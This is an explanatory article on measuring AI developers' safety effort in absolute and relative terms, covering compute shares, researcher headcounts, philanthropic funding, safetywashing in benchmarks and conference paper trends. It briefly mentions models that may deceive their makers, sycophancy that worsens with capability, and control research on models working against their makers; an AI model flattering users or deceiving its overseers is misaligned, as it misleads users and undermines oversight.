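# Absolute and capability-relative measures of AI safety effort

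## Amounts and ratios of safety effort

Safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and testing time that AI developers use to make their systems less likely to cause harm. An absolute measure gives the amount alone, such as the number of dollars, people or test hours. A relative measure divides that amount by a denominator, such as the developer's whole research budget, the capability of its models or the number of people who use them. The two measures often give conflicting results because AI developers have grown very fast. If a company doubles its safety staff in a year when it triples its total staff, its safety effort rises in absolute terms but falls relative to total staff.

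### What developers do with their compute

The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They spend much of their money on compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion.

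Some of that compute runs models for customers. Most of the rest goes to research, and only a small part of the research compute is used for the training runs that produce finished products. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. The remainder went to experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and similar work. For Anthropic in 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. This split is rough because Epoch worked from press reports of the company's projections.

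Safety work uses the same chips. Researchers test a new model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests and study why it behaves as it does. Once the model is on sale, smaller models called classifiers check its traffic for misuse. Safety effort therefore appears on both the research side and the customer side of the accounts, and counting only one side misses part of it.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly publish how they divide all their compute. Capabilities research is any research compute that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Non-capabilities research has little or no such effect. Their other categories include customer service, safeguard classifiers and idle chips. In their example disclosure, which uses illustrative figures rather than a real company's, capabilities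 research takes 64 percent of all compute, customer service 19 percent, idle chips 7 percent, and classifiers and non-capabilities research 4 percent each. The remaining 2 percent is customer traffic that the company later uses for training.

Few real companies have published anything like this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company proposes to track. The snapshot it released put safety work at about 6 percent of research compute for one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to check such figures because a developer could otherwise misdescribe its computing or hide some of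 it.

### The worry about a race to the bottom

People ask for these numbers largely because they suspect that competition reduces safety effort, a dynamic usually called a race to the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this could happen. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, and its rivals feel pressure to do the same. They all end up investing less in safety than they would have liked, and none gains an advantage. OpenAI expressed an early version of this worry in its Charter, its statement of principles, warning that late development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

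Economists have modelled the mechanism in several ways, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) briefly surveys the results. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This is decent evidence that falling behind tempts people to neglect safety, but weak evidence about companies, which have to consider regulators, customers and lawyers, and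 which choose among many levels of caution rather than two.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. The main example in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* is Anthropic, which had a reputation as the most safety-minded of the large developers but narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a group that has long warned about unregulated AI, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". But the same report also describes how Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and its app climbed to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so caution can also attract customers. Liability, coordination between firms and the commercial value of reliable systems can encourage safety too, as *How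 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges. Whether competition lowers safety in a given industry is therefore an empirical question.

The answer depends on whether "lowers" refers to the amount of safety effort or its share of resources. In the model with a fixed pool of resources, whatever goes to speed comes out of safety, so the amount and the share fall together. Real developers do not have a fixed pool. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. When resources grow this fast, a company can put more into safety every year even as safety's share steadily falls.

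### When a ratio falls

If safety effort E grows by a factor a over a year and the denominator D grows by a factor b, the ratio changes from E/D to (aE)/(bD), so it is multiplied by a/b. The ratio falls whenever b is larger than a, even if effort has doubled or grown tenfold.

A developer's safety share, meaning its safety effort as a fraction of a total of the same kind, can fall quickly at current growth rates even while its safety effort grows. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If a developer's total compute quadruples each year while its safety compute doubles, its safety share halves each year. A share of 8 percent would fall to 1 percent after three years, though the safety team would have eight times its original compute.

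Equivalently, safety's share of resources falls when safety receives a smaller share of new resources than it had of the old ones. For example, if a developer gives its safety researchers a smaller share of the next chip delivery than they have of its existing chips, their share drops even though they lose no chips.

### An invented developer

The table below follows one developer through one year. All of its figures are invented, and a "unit" is an arbitrary amount of compute.

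| Invented example | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (units) | 100 | 400 | × 4 |
| Safety compute (units) | 5 | 12 | × 2.4 |
| Users (millions) | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Safety share of compute | 5% | 3% | × 0.6 |
| Safety compute per million users (units) | 0.05 | 0.08 | × 1.6 |
| *If the new models are much more dangerous:* | | | |
| Required effort (units) | 4 | 24 | × 6 |
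| Coverage ratio | 1.25 | 0.5 | × 0.4 |
| *If the new models are a little more dangerous:* | | | |
| Required effort (units) | 4 | 8 | × 2 |
| Coverage ratio | 1.25 | 1.5 | × 1.2 |

In the first five rows, safety compute grew 2.4 times, but its share of total compute fell from 5 to 3 percent because total compute grew faster. Safety got 7 of the 300 new units, or a little over 2 percent. To hold the share at 5 percent, the developer would have needed 20 units of safety compute at the end of the year, and it had 12. A company spokesman could truthfully announce that safety compute had more than doubled, and a critic could just as truthfully say that safety's share of compute had fallen by two-fifths.

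Dividing safety compute by the number of users gives a third answer. Safety compute per user rose over the past year, because the number of users grew by half and safety compute grew faster. Which denominator makes sense depends on the harm one fears. If the fear is that a chatbot will give bad advice to a vulnerable person, dividing by users is sensible. If the fear is that research on more powerful models will run ahead of research on controlling them, safety's share of compute is more relevant, and the number of users hardly matters.

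### Required effort and the coverage ratio

Whether a developer does enough depends on the required effort, which is the safety effort needed to keep risk at a stated level for a given system and use. Neither the share nor the effort per user takes this into account. The coverage ratio is actual effort divided by required effort. It is above 1 when the developer does more than required and below 1 when it does less.

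In the invented case, the developer begins with 5 units of effort against a required 4, a coverage ratio of 1.25. If during the year it trains models that can plan and carry out cyberattacks, and the many extra tests and new safeguards raise required effort to 24 units, its 12 units cover half of what is needed. If instead most of the new compute goes to running many more copies of a model not much more dangerous than the old one, and required effort rises only to 8 units, the same 12 units give a ratio of 1.5. The first five rows of the table are identical in the two cases, as is every figure an auditor could take from the company's accounts, even though coverage falls in one case and rises in the other.

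Required effort can change faster or slower than the company's spending. In related work on race theory, covered by the survey in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that advance toward a rising safety threshold and share a risk of disaster. They found that low risk sustains endless racing and high risk rules it out, and that the firms find it harder to hold back when each can hide its capabilities from the other. Observers face a similar difficulty in estimating required effort, since much of what determines it happens inside the company.

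Required effort depends on a stated level of acceptable risk, so two people who agree on every fact about a model can still get different coverage ratios if one tolerates less danger. Required effort is also an estimate, based on a judgement of the hazard, which is the probability per unit of time that a specified harm occurs given that it has not yet occurred. Such estimates can be wide, and a coverage ratio somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 does not show whether effort is sufficient, though that is still the right question to ask.

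### Growth, pace and sufficiency

Arguments about safety effort conflate whether the effort grew, whether it kept pace, and whether it is enough. An absolute measure shows whether effort grew, and a relative measure shows whether it kept pace, provided the point of comparison is specified. Only the coverage ratio bears directly on whether the effort is enough.

It is easy to confuse one with another. Suppose a spokesman is asked whether the company does enough and replies that its safety compute has more than doubled. He has answered a question about growth, while a critic who replies that the share has fallen to 3 percent has answered one about pace. Either might be right about sufficiency, but neither has given a reason, because neither has mentioned required effort. This confusion can make a company look better or worse than it is. If the invented developer had raised its safety compute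 to 40 units, its share would have doubled to 10 percent, but with a required effort of 60 units it would have gone from ample coverage to covering two-thirds of the need.

Even when safety effort is divided by required effort, the trend in the ratio doesn't show whether effort is sufficient. If this coverage ratio falls from 3 to 2, effort is not keeping pace with need, but the developer still does twice what the stated risk level requires. A developer whose ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.4 is catching up but still falls dangerously short.

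Different versions of the race-to-the-bottom worry belong to different questions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes the risk that model development outpaces safeguards and safety investment, which is a claim about pace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes companies investing less in safety than they would prefer. That compares their investment with what it would have been without rivals, which no company's accounts record. It could be true even of a company whose safety effort grows every year, or whose safety share grows. Anthropic's narrower promise to delay dangerous models doesn't fit neatly under any of the three questions. A company can loosen a commitment while hiring more safety researchers, and no measure of money, staff or compute will show the loosening.

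## Counting safety effort in absolute terms

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author repeated the estimate three years later and counted about 1,100 people. About 600 of them did technical research, such as testing models or studying their inner workings, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

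### How the headcount works

The author searched for organisations that work on AI safety, looked through their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, guessed how many full-time workers each one devoted to the subject, and added up the guesses. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and 45 others. The larger technical entries include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body (50 workers); Anthropic (40); METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities (31); and Google DeepMind (30). OpenAI has 15.

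This method leaves out people who do safety research at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, including many university researchers, several Chinese institutes, and engineers at AI companies who spend part of their week on safety. It also lists 10 workers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, though one of the center's researchers put the number at 18. The gap may be very large. In an automated sorting of research papers, only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. The list also overcounts, though probably by less than it omits. It includes one organisation twice and credits a Cambridge research centre with 25 workers when perhaps a quarter of the centre's work is relevant.

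The growth rate is less certain than the totals. The count of technical staff doubled in three years, or about 26 percent a year, but the 2025 list covers more organisations than the 2022 one, so some of the increase is people who were already working in 2022 but were not counted. A curve fitted to the 2025 list gives 21 percent a year. That is probably too low, because the curve uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding. This puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is even less certain, since people disagree more about who belongs in that group.

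There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, though an April 2026 review of hiring in the field called for one. The review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships during the year, about twice the whole 2025 workforce. Many of them will not find or want jobs in the field, and employers are short of senior people to supervise them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which means a few hundred people at most. That is consistent with the 2025 list if the list misses some company staff.

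### Money

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two institutes, and $6.56 million in 2016. It counted only organisations that worked explicitly on the danger that superintelligent machines could pose to human survival.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

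| Funder (millions of dollars) | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | 138 |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The sum more than triples, but much of the increase is uncertain. Coefficient's $409 million is the total of grants it has already published, while the $1 billion is a plan for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation figure is Manifund's estimate, and by November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Longview's $200 million was a target on a web page it has since taken down.

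Some money is also counted twice. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, gets part of its budget from Coefficient. Adding what safety organisations receive to what funders give would count more money twice. The research nonprofit FAR.AI obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but the donors included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are all already in the bulletin.

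Governments contribute staff and grants. In the 2025 headcount, the UK's AI Security Institute has 75 workers across technical and policy work, the European AI Office has 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million that is only partly public money because its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Two US federal research agencies run AI Forge, a programme that offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year.

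Philanthropic totals could fall as well as rise. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American giving of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The Next Web pointed out in September 2026 that this ties the funding of independent scrutiny of AI companies to those companies' market value.

### Which work counts as safety

All of these totals depend on what counts as safety work. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions by asking people to compare answers and rewarding the answers they prefer. A developer could reasonably count this as safety work, since a model that misunderstands its user can do damage. But customers pay for a model that does what they ask, so the developer would do the work anyway. Dean and Larsen's scheme would treat it as capabilities research.

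Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, is among the largest categories in the 2025 headcount. People who worry that a model might deceive its makers count it as safety work because it could reveal reasons that the model does not state, but those who care mainly about today's harms might not. An engineer could also use the same knowledge to build a better product.

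Cybersecurity is harder to classify. Security staff keep thieves from stealing a model and hackers from taking it over, and Coefficient includes security in its figure of $351 million for 2025. A count of what a company does for safety beyond its commercial interest would leave out most security work, because any firm with valuable secrets has to guard them.

Content moderation means blocking abusive, sexual or violent material and the users who seek it. It is the core of safety for a regulator concerned with children but hardly matters to someone concerned with human extinction. Neither the 2017 funding figures nor the 2025 headcount has a category for it.

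Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, are the least controversial kind of safety effort, and almost everyone would count them. But a test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result, so a strict count might include only the tests whose results can delay or change a release.

### Capability spillover

Instruction training is hard to classify because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Advances in capability that result from safety work are called capability spillovers, or "capabilities externalities" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). The paper argues that greater general ability has mixed effects on safety, so a researcher who raises a safety score by making the whole model smarter may not have reduced the danger. It advises researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability,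 and to avoid spillover altogether if possible. They could, for example, work on matching a model's confidence to its accuracy instead of on raising its accuracy.

Researchers sometimes acknowledge spillover in their own work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on training models with specialised human feedback, includes a safety checklist which acknowledges that better models of human preferences may lead to further capability gains. An accurate count would therefore also include some safety spending under capability, but there is no obvious rule for dividing it.

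Capability work also benefits safety. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the separation of safety from capability a "false dichotomy". Taken far enough, this view would count a developer's whole research budget as safety effort. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* tested the idea on 477 safety papers and posts, mostly from 2019 to 2025. A language model graded how much each one's main result depended on the most capable models of its time. Only 2.7 percent needed such models. Stronger models helped in another 33 percent, but the researchers had also shown the main result on weaker ones. The remaining 64 percent used weaker models or none. Among the most-cited quarter, only 7.3 percent needed the most capable models. This is decent evidence against counting all capability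 work as safety work, though it can't show which problems researchers would have overlooked if models had stopped improving.

### The safetywashing study

If safety and capability often rise together, a safety score can improve simply because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability index, weighting the benchmarks so that the index captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 percent.

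They then calculated the rank correlation between this index and each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

A benchmark of everyday moral judgement had a correlation of 0.82 with the index. The correlation was 0.81 for a benchmark of truthfulness and 0.79 for one of conversational quality, which researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences. Three of the bias tests had weak correlations. More capable models were somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was clearly worse in them (−0.67). About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability.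 Ren and colleagues called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

The choice of score could determine the result. Suppose a model gives some answers with confidence c, and a fraction p of them is right. The Brier score, a common measure of whether confidence is well judged, is the average of (p − c)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when confidence matches the success rate. The second term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 percent, even if the model's confidence is badly judged. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a score based on the first term alone.

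A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. A model that tells fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the cause. But a developer can raise the score for such a property by training a larger model, so a higher score is not evidence of any safety effort.

Later work supports the general finding but shows that the result depends heavily on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose unsafe actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In one benchmark, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the score for correctly labeling harmless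 records as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that labeled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, although the correlations for privacy and unsafe behaviour were negative. The bias score that companies most often report behaved more like a test of reasoning. In refusal tests, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a pattern that general ability does not explain. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and also found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings.

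### Totals that rise without new work

Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which ordinary research gets labeled as safety research. Work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher gets the label by association, companies use it for public relations, and academics use it to attract grants. Each increases the measured amount of safety effort without any additional work. Suppose a company has 100 people in alignment, interpretability and testing, and 300 in security and moderation. If it moves them all into a new safety department, its safety staff rises from 100 to 400, even though everyone's job stays the same.

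Totals can also shrink in this way. In late September 2026, the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks. According to Manifund, this seems to have happened because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

Pay causes a different problem, because spending is the number of workers multiplied by the cost of each. Ten researchers at $150,000 each cost $1.5 million. If rival employers push their pay to $450,000, the same ten cost $4.5 million, so spending triples without anyone new being hired. A budget that had only doubled would now pay for six or seven people.

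Something like this happened in 2016, when several researchers left nonprofits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that such a move could raise the recorded cost of a researcher about tenfold. Better colleagues and more computing power might also have made the researcher more productive, but probably not ten times more. Headcounts aren't affected by changes in pay, but relabelling can distort them just as easily.

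### What an absolute count is good for

Some safety work needs a minimum level of resources, and for that work the absolute amount matters more than the share of a budget. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end Nvidia chips to run their benchmarks. A developer with a hundred times the research budget would need the same number of hours for the same study, and a university group that can't afford those hours can't do the study even if it spends all its money on safety.

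A test that is too small can also give the wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues had results for seven models, two of their benchmarks seemed to conflict, because models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

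Absolute counts can also reveal bottlenecks. In early 2026 only 30 to 60 people in the world worked as AI safety grantmakers, and they passed over promising projects because they had no time to consider them. More money would not have solved this problem, which does not show up in the funding totals or the overall headcount of 1,100.

Fixed work done by one group can also reduce the effort everyone else needs. Desai and colleagues published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results with fairly little effort. The comparison would add almost nothing to a count of safety effort, because most of the work is already done.

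## Safety's share of research compute, staff and publications

A safety share can be a share of compute, staff or published papers. It is the simplest relative measure because the units cancel, so an observer can compare a developer with ten thousand chips to one with a million. Unlike a count, it also shows how a developer divides its resources. A developer that uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety uses nearly 16 times as much for other research.

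Safety's share of compute depends on which total is used and what counts as safety. In Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure, non-capabilities research takes 4 percent of all compute, or about 6 percent of research compute (4 of 68 units). If the company also counts its safeguard classifiers, safety takes 8 percent of all compute. The company could truthfully publish any of these figures.

### How Anthropic arrived at 6 percent

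Anthropic's 6 percent is the company's own estimate for 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic says it tracks compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

The amount of compute is much easier to verify than its purpose. An auditor can count chips, and a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

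Anthropic used a classifier to sort its computing work into categories. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's post, outsiders could check the result only if Anthropic published its category definitions along with the figures and someone reran the classifier on a random sample of the work.

Rerunning the classifier would show whether the company reported its output honestly, but not whether the classifier was right. Small errors matter a lot when the share is small. If the classifier recognises all safety work but wrongly labels 3 percent of other research as safety, a measured share of 6 percent would include about 2.9 points of mislabelled work, and the true share would be about 3.1 percent. If the classifier never mislabels other research but misses half the safety work, a measured share of 6 percent would correspond to a true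 share of 12 percent.

Dean and Larsen propose a check that would catch some of these errors. Companies would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what code and data. They would then publish descriptions of, for example, 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category were really capabilities work, the chance that none of it appeared among 30 independent draws would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The check is good at detecting an inflated share. It can't detect safety work filed under capabilities, but a company has little reason to misfile work that way on purpose.

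Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, the error could be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share. With that margin of error, auditors could easily tell whether capabilities research takes 20 or 60 percent of compute, but not whether safety takes 3 or 6 percent.

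Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data, comparable to the access its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor compute allocation along with the company's other measurements. This would be a better check on whether the company reports its measurements honestly than on whether they are accurate, unless the evaluators also read samples of the work.

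The estimate also covers only one week. In its stock market filing, quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. It can therefore move chips between uses quickly, and a large new training run can lower that week's safety share even if safety researchers keep all their chips. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would show whether 6 percent is typical.

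### Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute

The 6 percent figure leaves out the compute that serves customers. Anthropic's accounts help fill this gap. In October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026.

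Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in that half-year. The rest, at least 73 percent, included research and model development, free users, and the company's internal use. If all of that 73 percent were research, safety's share of all compute would be 0.06 × 0.73, or about 4.4 percent. The true figure could be lower, because free users and internal use account for some of the 73 percent, or higher, because paying customers may have used less than 27 percent.

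| Research as a share of all compute | Safety as a share of all compute | Safety compute over half a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | $270 million |
| 60% | 3.6% | $320 million |
| 73% | 4.4% | $390 million |
| 83% | 5.0% | $450 million |

Each row applies the 6 percent from July to the spending of the previous six months. As the lowest row shows, safety would exceed 5 percent of all compute only if research took more than 83 percent, which seems unlikely. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing allocates less than a third of the compute bill to serving customers and most of it to research and development. Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60 percent in 2025. Safety research therefore probably took between 3 and 5 percent of Anthropic's compute in mid-2026.

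The calculation combines a dollar figure from the filing with the July estimate, which is in compute. If safety researchers tend to use older, cheaper chips, their share of spending is smaller than their share of compute. More importantly, the figure covers only research, not the classifiers that check customer traffic.

### Staff

Published evidence on staff is weaker, because calculating a share requires both the number of safety workers and the total number of employees, which come from different sources. The 2025 headcount and Olson's rough estimate cover only safety workers. If the companies had 300 safety workers among 10,000 employees, the share would be 3 percent. If they had 200 among 15,000, it would be 1.3 percent. Both totals are invented to show how much the share depends on the total number of employees.

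Total staff is also a poor denominator for many purposes, because a company that hires a thousand salespeople lowers its safety share without changing how it builds models. Research staff is a better denominator for judging whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities research, while total staff is better for judging the company's priorities. Even so, total staff counts a lawyer who negotiates a data centre lease as much as a researcher.

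A staff share becomes much more useful next to a compute share. Dividing safety's share of research compute by its share of research staff gives the compute available to the average safety researcher relative to the average researcher:

(safety compute ÷ safety staff) ÷ (research compute ÷ research staff) = compute share ÷ staff share

If safety had 6 percent of a company's research compute and 12 percent of its research staff, each safety researcher would have half the company's average compute per researcher. With 3 percent of the staff, each would have twice the average.

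A company can have a low ratio and still give its safety team enough resources. Reading a model's answers for signs of deception takes far less computing than training the model, and most of the 477 safety papers and posts described in the previous section used weaker models or none. A compute share can therefore understate safety effort at a company whose safety work mostly needs people, and a staff share can understate it where a few people run large experiments. But a ratio that keeps falling while safety researchers complain of a shortage would be good evidence that the shortage is real.

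### Conference papers

The trend in published research is the opposite. Machine learning researchers present much of their work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which accept between 20 and 30 percent of submissions. A language model classified all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 through ICLR and ICML 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. It placed each paper in one of four classes: AI safety, meaning the dangers of advanced and misaligned systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

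| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the total number of accepted papers grew 4.4-fold, so safety's share rose 25-fold. The missing NeurIPS papers should not change the 2026 share much, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

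Safety's share of accepted papers depends heavily on which fields count as safety. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended. These are two of the fields that are hardest to separate from capability work, and excluding them would lower safety's share over the whole period from 4.2 to 2.2 percent. Only 117 papers, or 0.2 percent of all accepted papers, are on tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of models in use, or control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its makers.

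The trend is more reliable than the level, because one model applied the same definition to every year. But the model read only titles and abstracts, where authors promote their work. If researchers in 2026 were more likely than those in 2019 to describe a robustness experiment as a contribution to safety, some of the growth reflects a change in wording. Such a change is unlikely to explain a 25-fold increase, but it might explain a good part of the jump from 1.5 to 4.2 percent between 2023 and 2024, when interest in the subject was growing quickly.

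Most of the rise has no bearing on whether AI companies were devoting more of their research to safety. Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. That is at most 232 papers, or a tenth of the total, because some may be counted twice. The companies led fewer still, with Google DeepMind leading 42. Known safety organisations and funders produced or funded 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 but only about a sixth of those in 2026, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety field, many of them presumably at universities.

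These numbers are also counts, and finding the safety share of a company's publications would require dividing them by the total number of papers its staff published. Even that share would be a doubtful guide to the company's effort. If a company stopped publishing its capabilities research to keep it from competitors, its safety share would rise towards 100 percent even though its researchers were doing the same work. A company that put its safety findings in blog posts and technical reports would appear to do less safety work than it did, because conference proceedings do not include them.

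A paper count, unlike a measure of compute, gives equal weight to a mathematical argument that took two people a month and an experiment that occupied thousands of chips, so it is a poor measure of what companies spend. It does reasonably reflect what researchers choose to study, and by that measure safety went from a tiny specialism to about one paper in twelve.

### Targets stated as shares

Several people have proposed minimum shares for safety, and OpenAI promised one in 2023. Gan recounts that the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, over the next four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year after the promise. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left at the same time and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

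The pledge was phrased as a share, but it was an absolute amount, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by a fixed date. Suppose a company has secured 100 units and promises 20 of them. If its compute triples every year, the rate at which You estimates OpenAI's spending on compute grows, it has 2,700 units after three years, and the promised 20 are 0.7 percent of that. OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety's share of its compute became negligible.

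Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The amount required rises with the budget, so growth can't erode it as it does OpenAI's pledge. It is also a much larger commitment. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of it, though the comparison is loose because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" probably covers more than Anthropic's category does.

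If a developer with a fixed research budget of 100 units raised safety's share from 6 to 33 percent, its other research would fall from 94 units to 67, a drop of 29 percent. If the budget instead quadrupled over the same year, other research would still almost triple, to about 267 units, while safety research would grow 22-fold, to about 133. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and the developer could hardly find enough of them to use that much money well.

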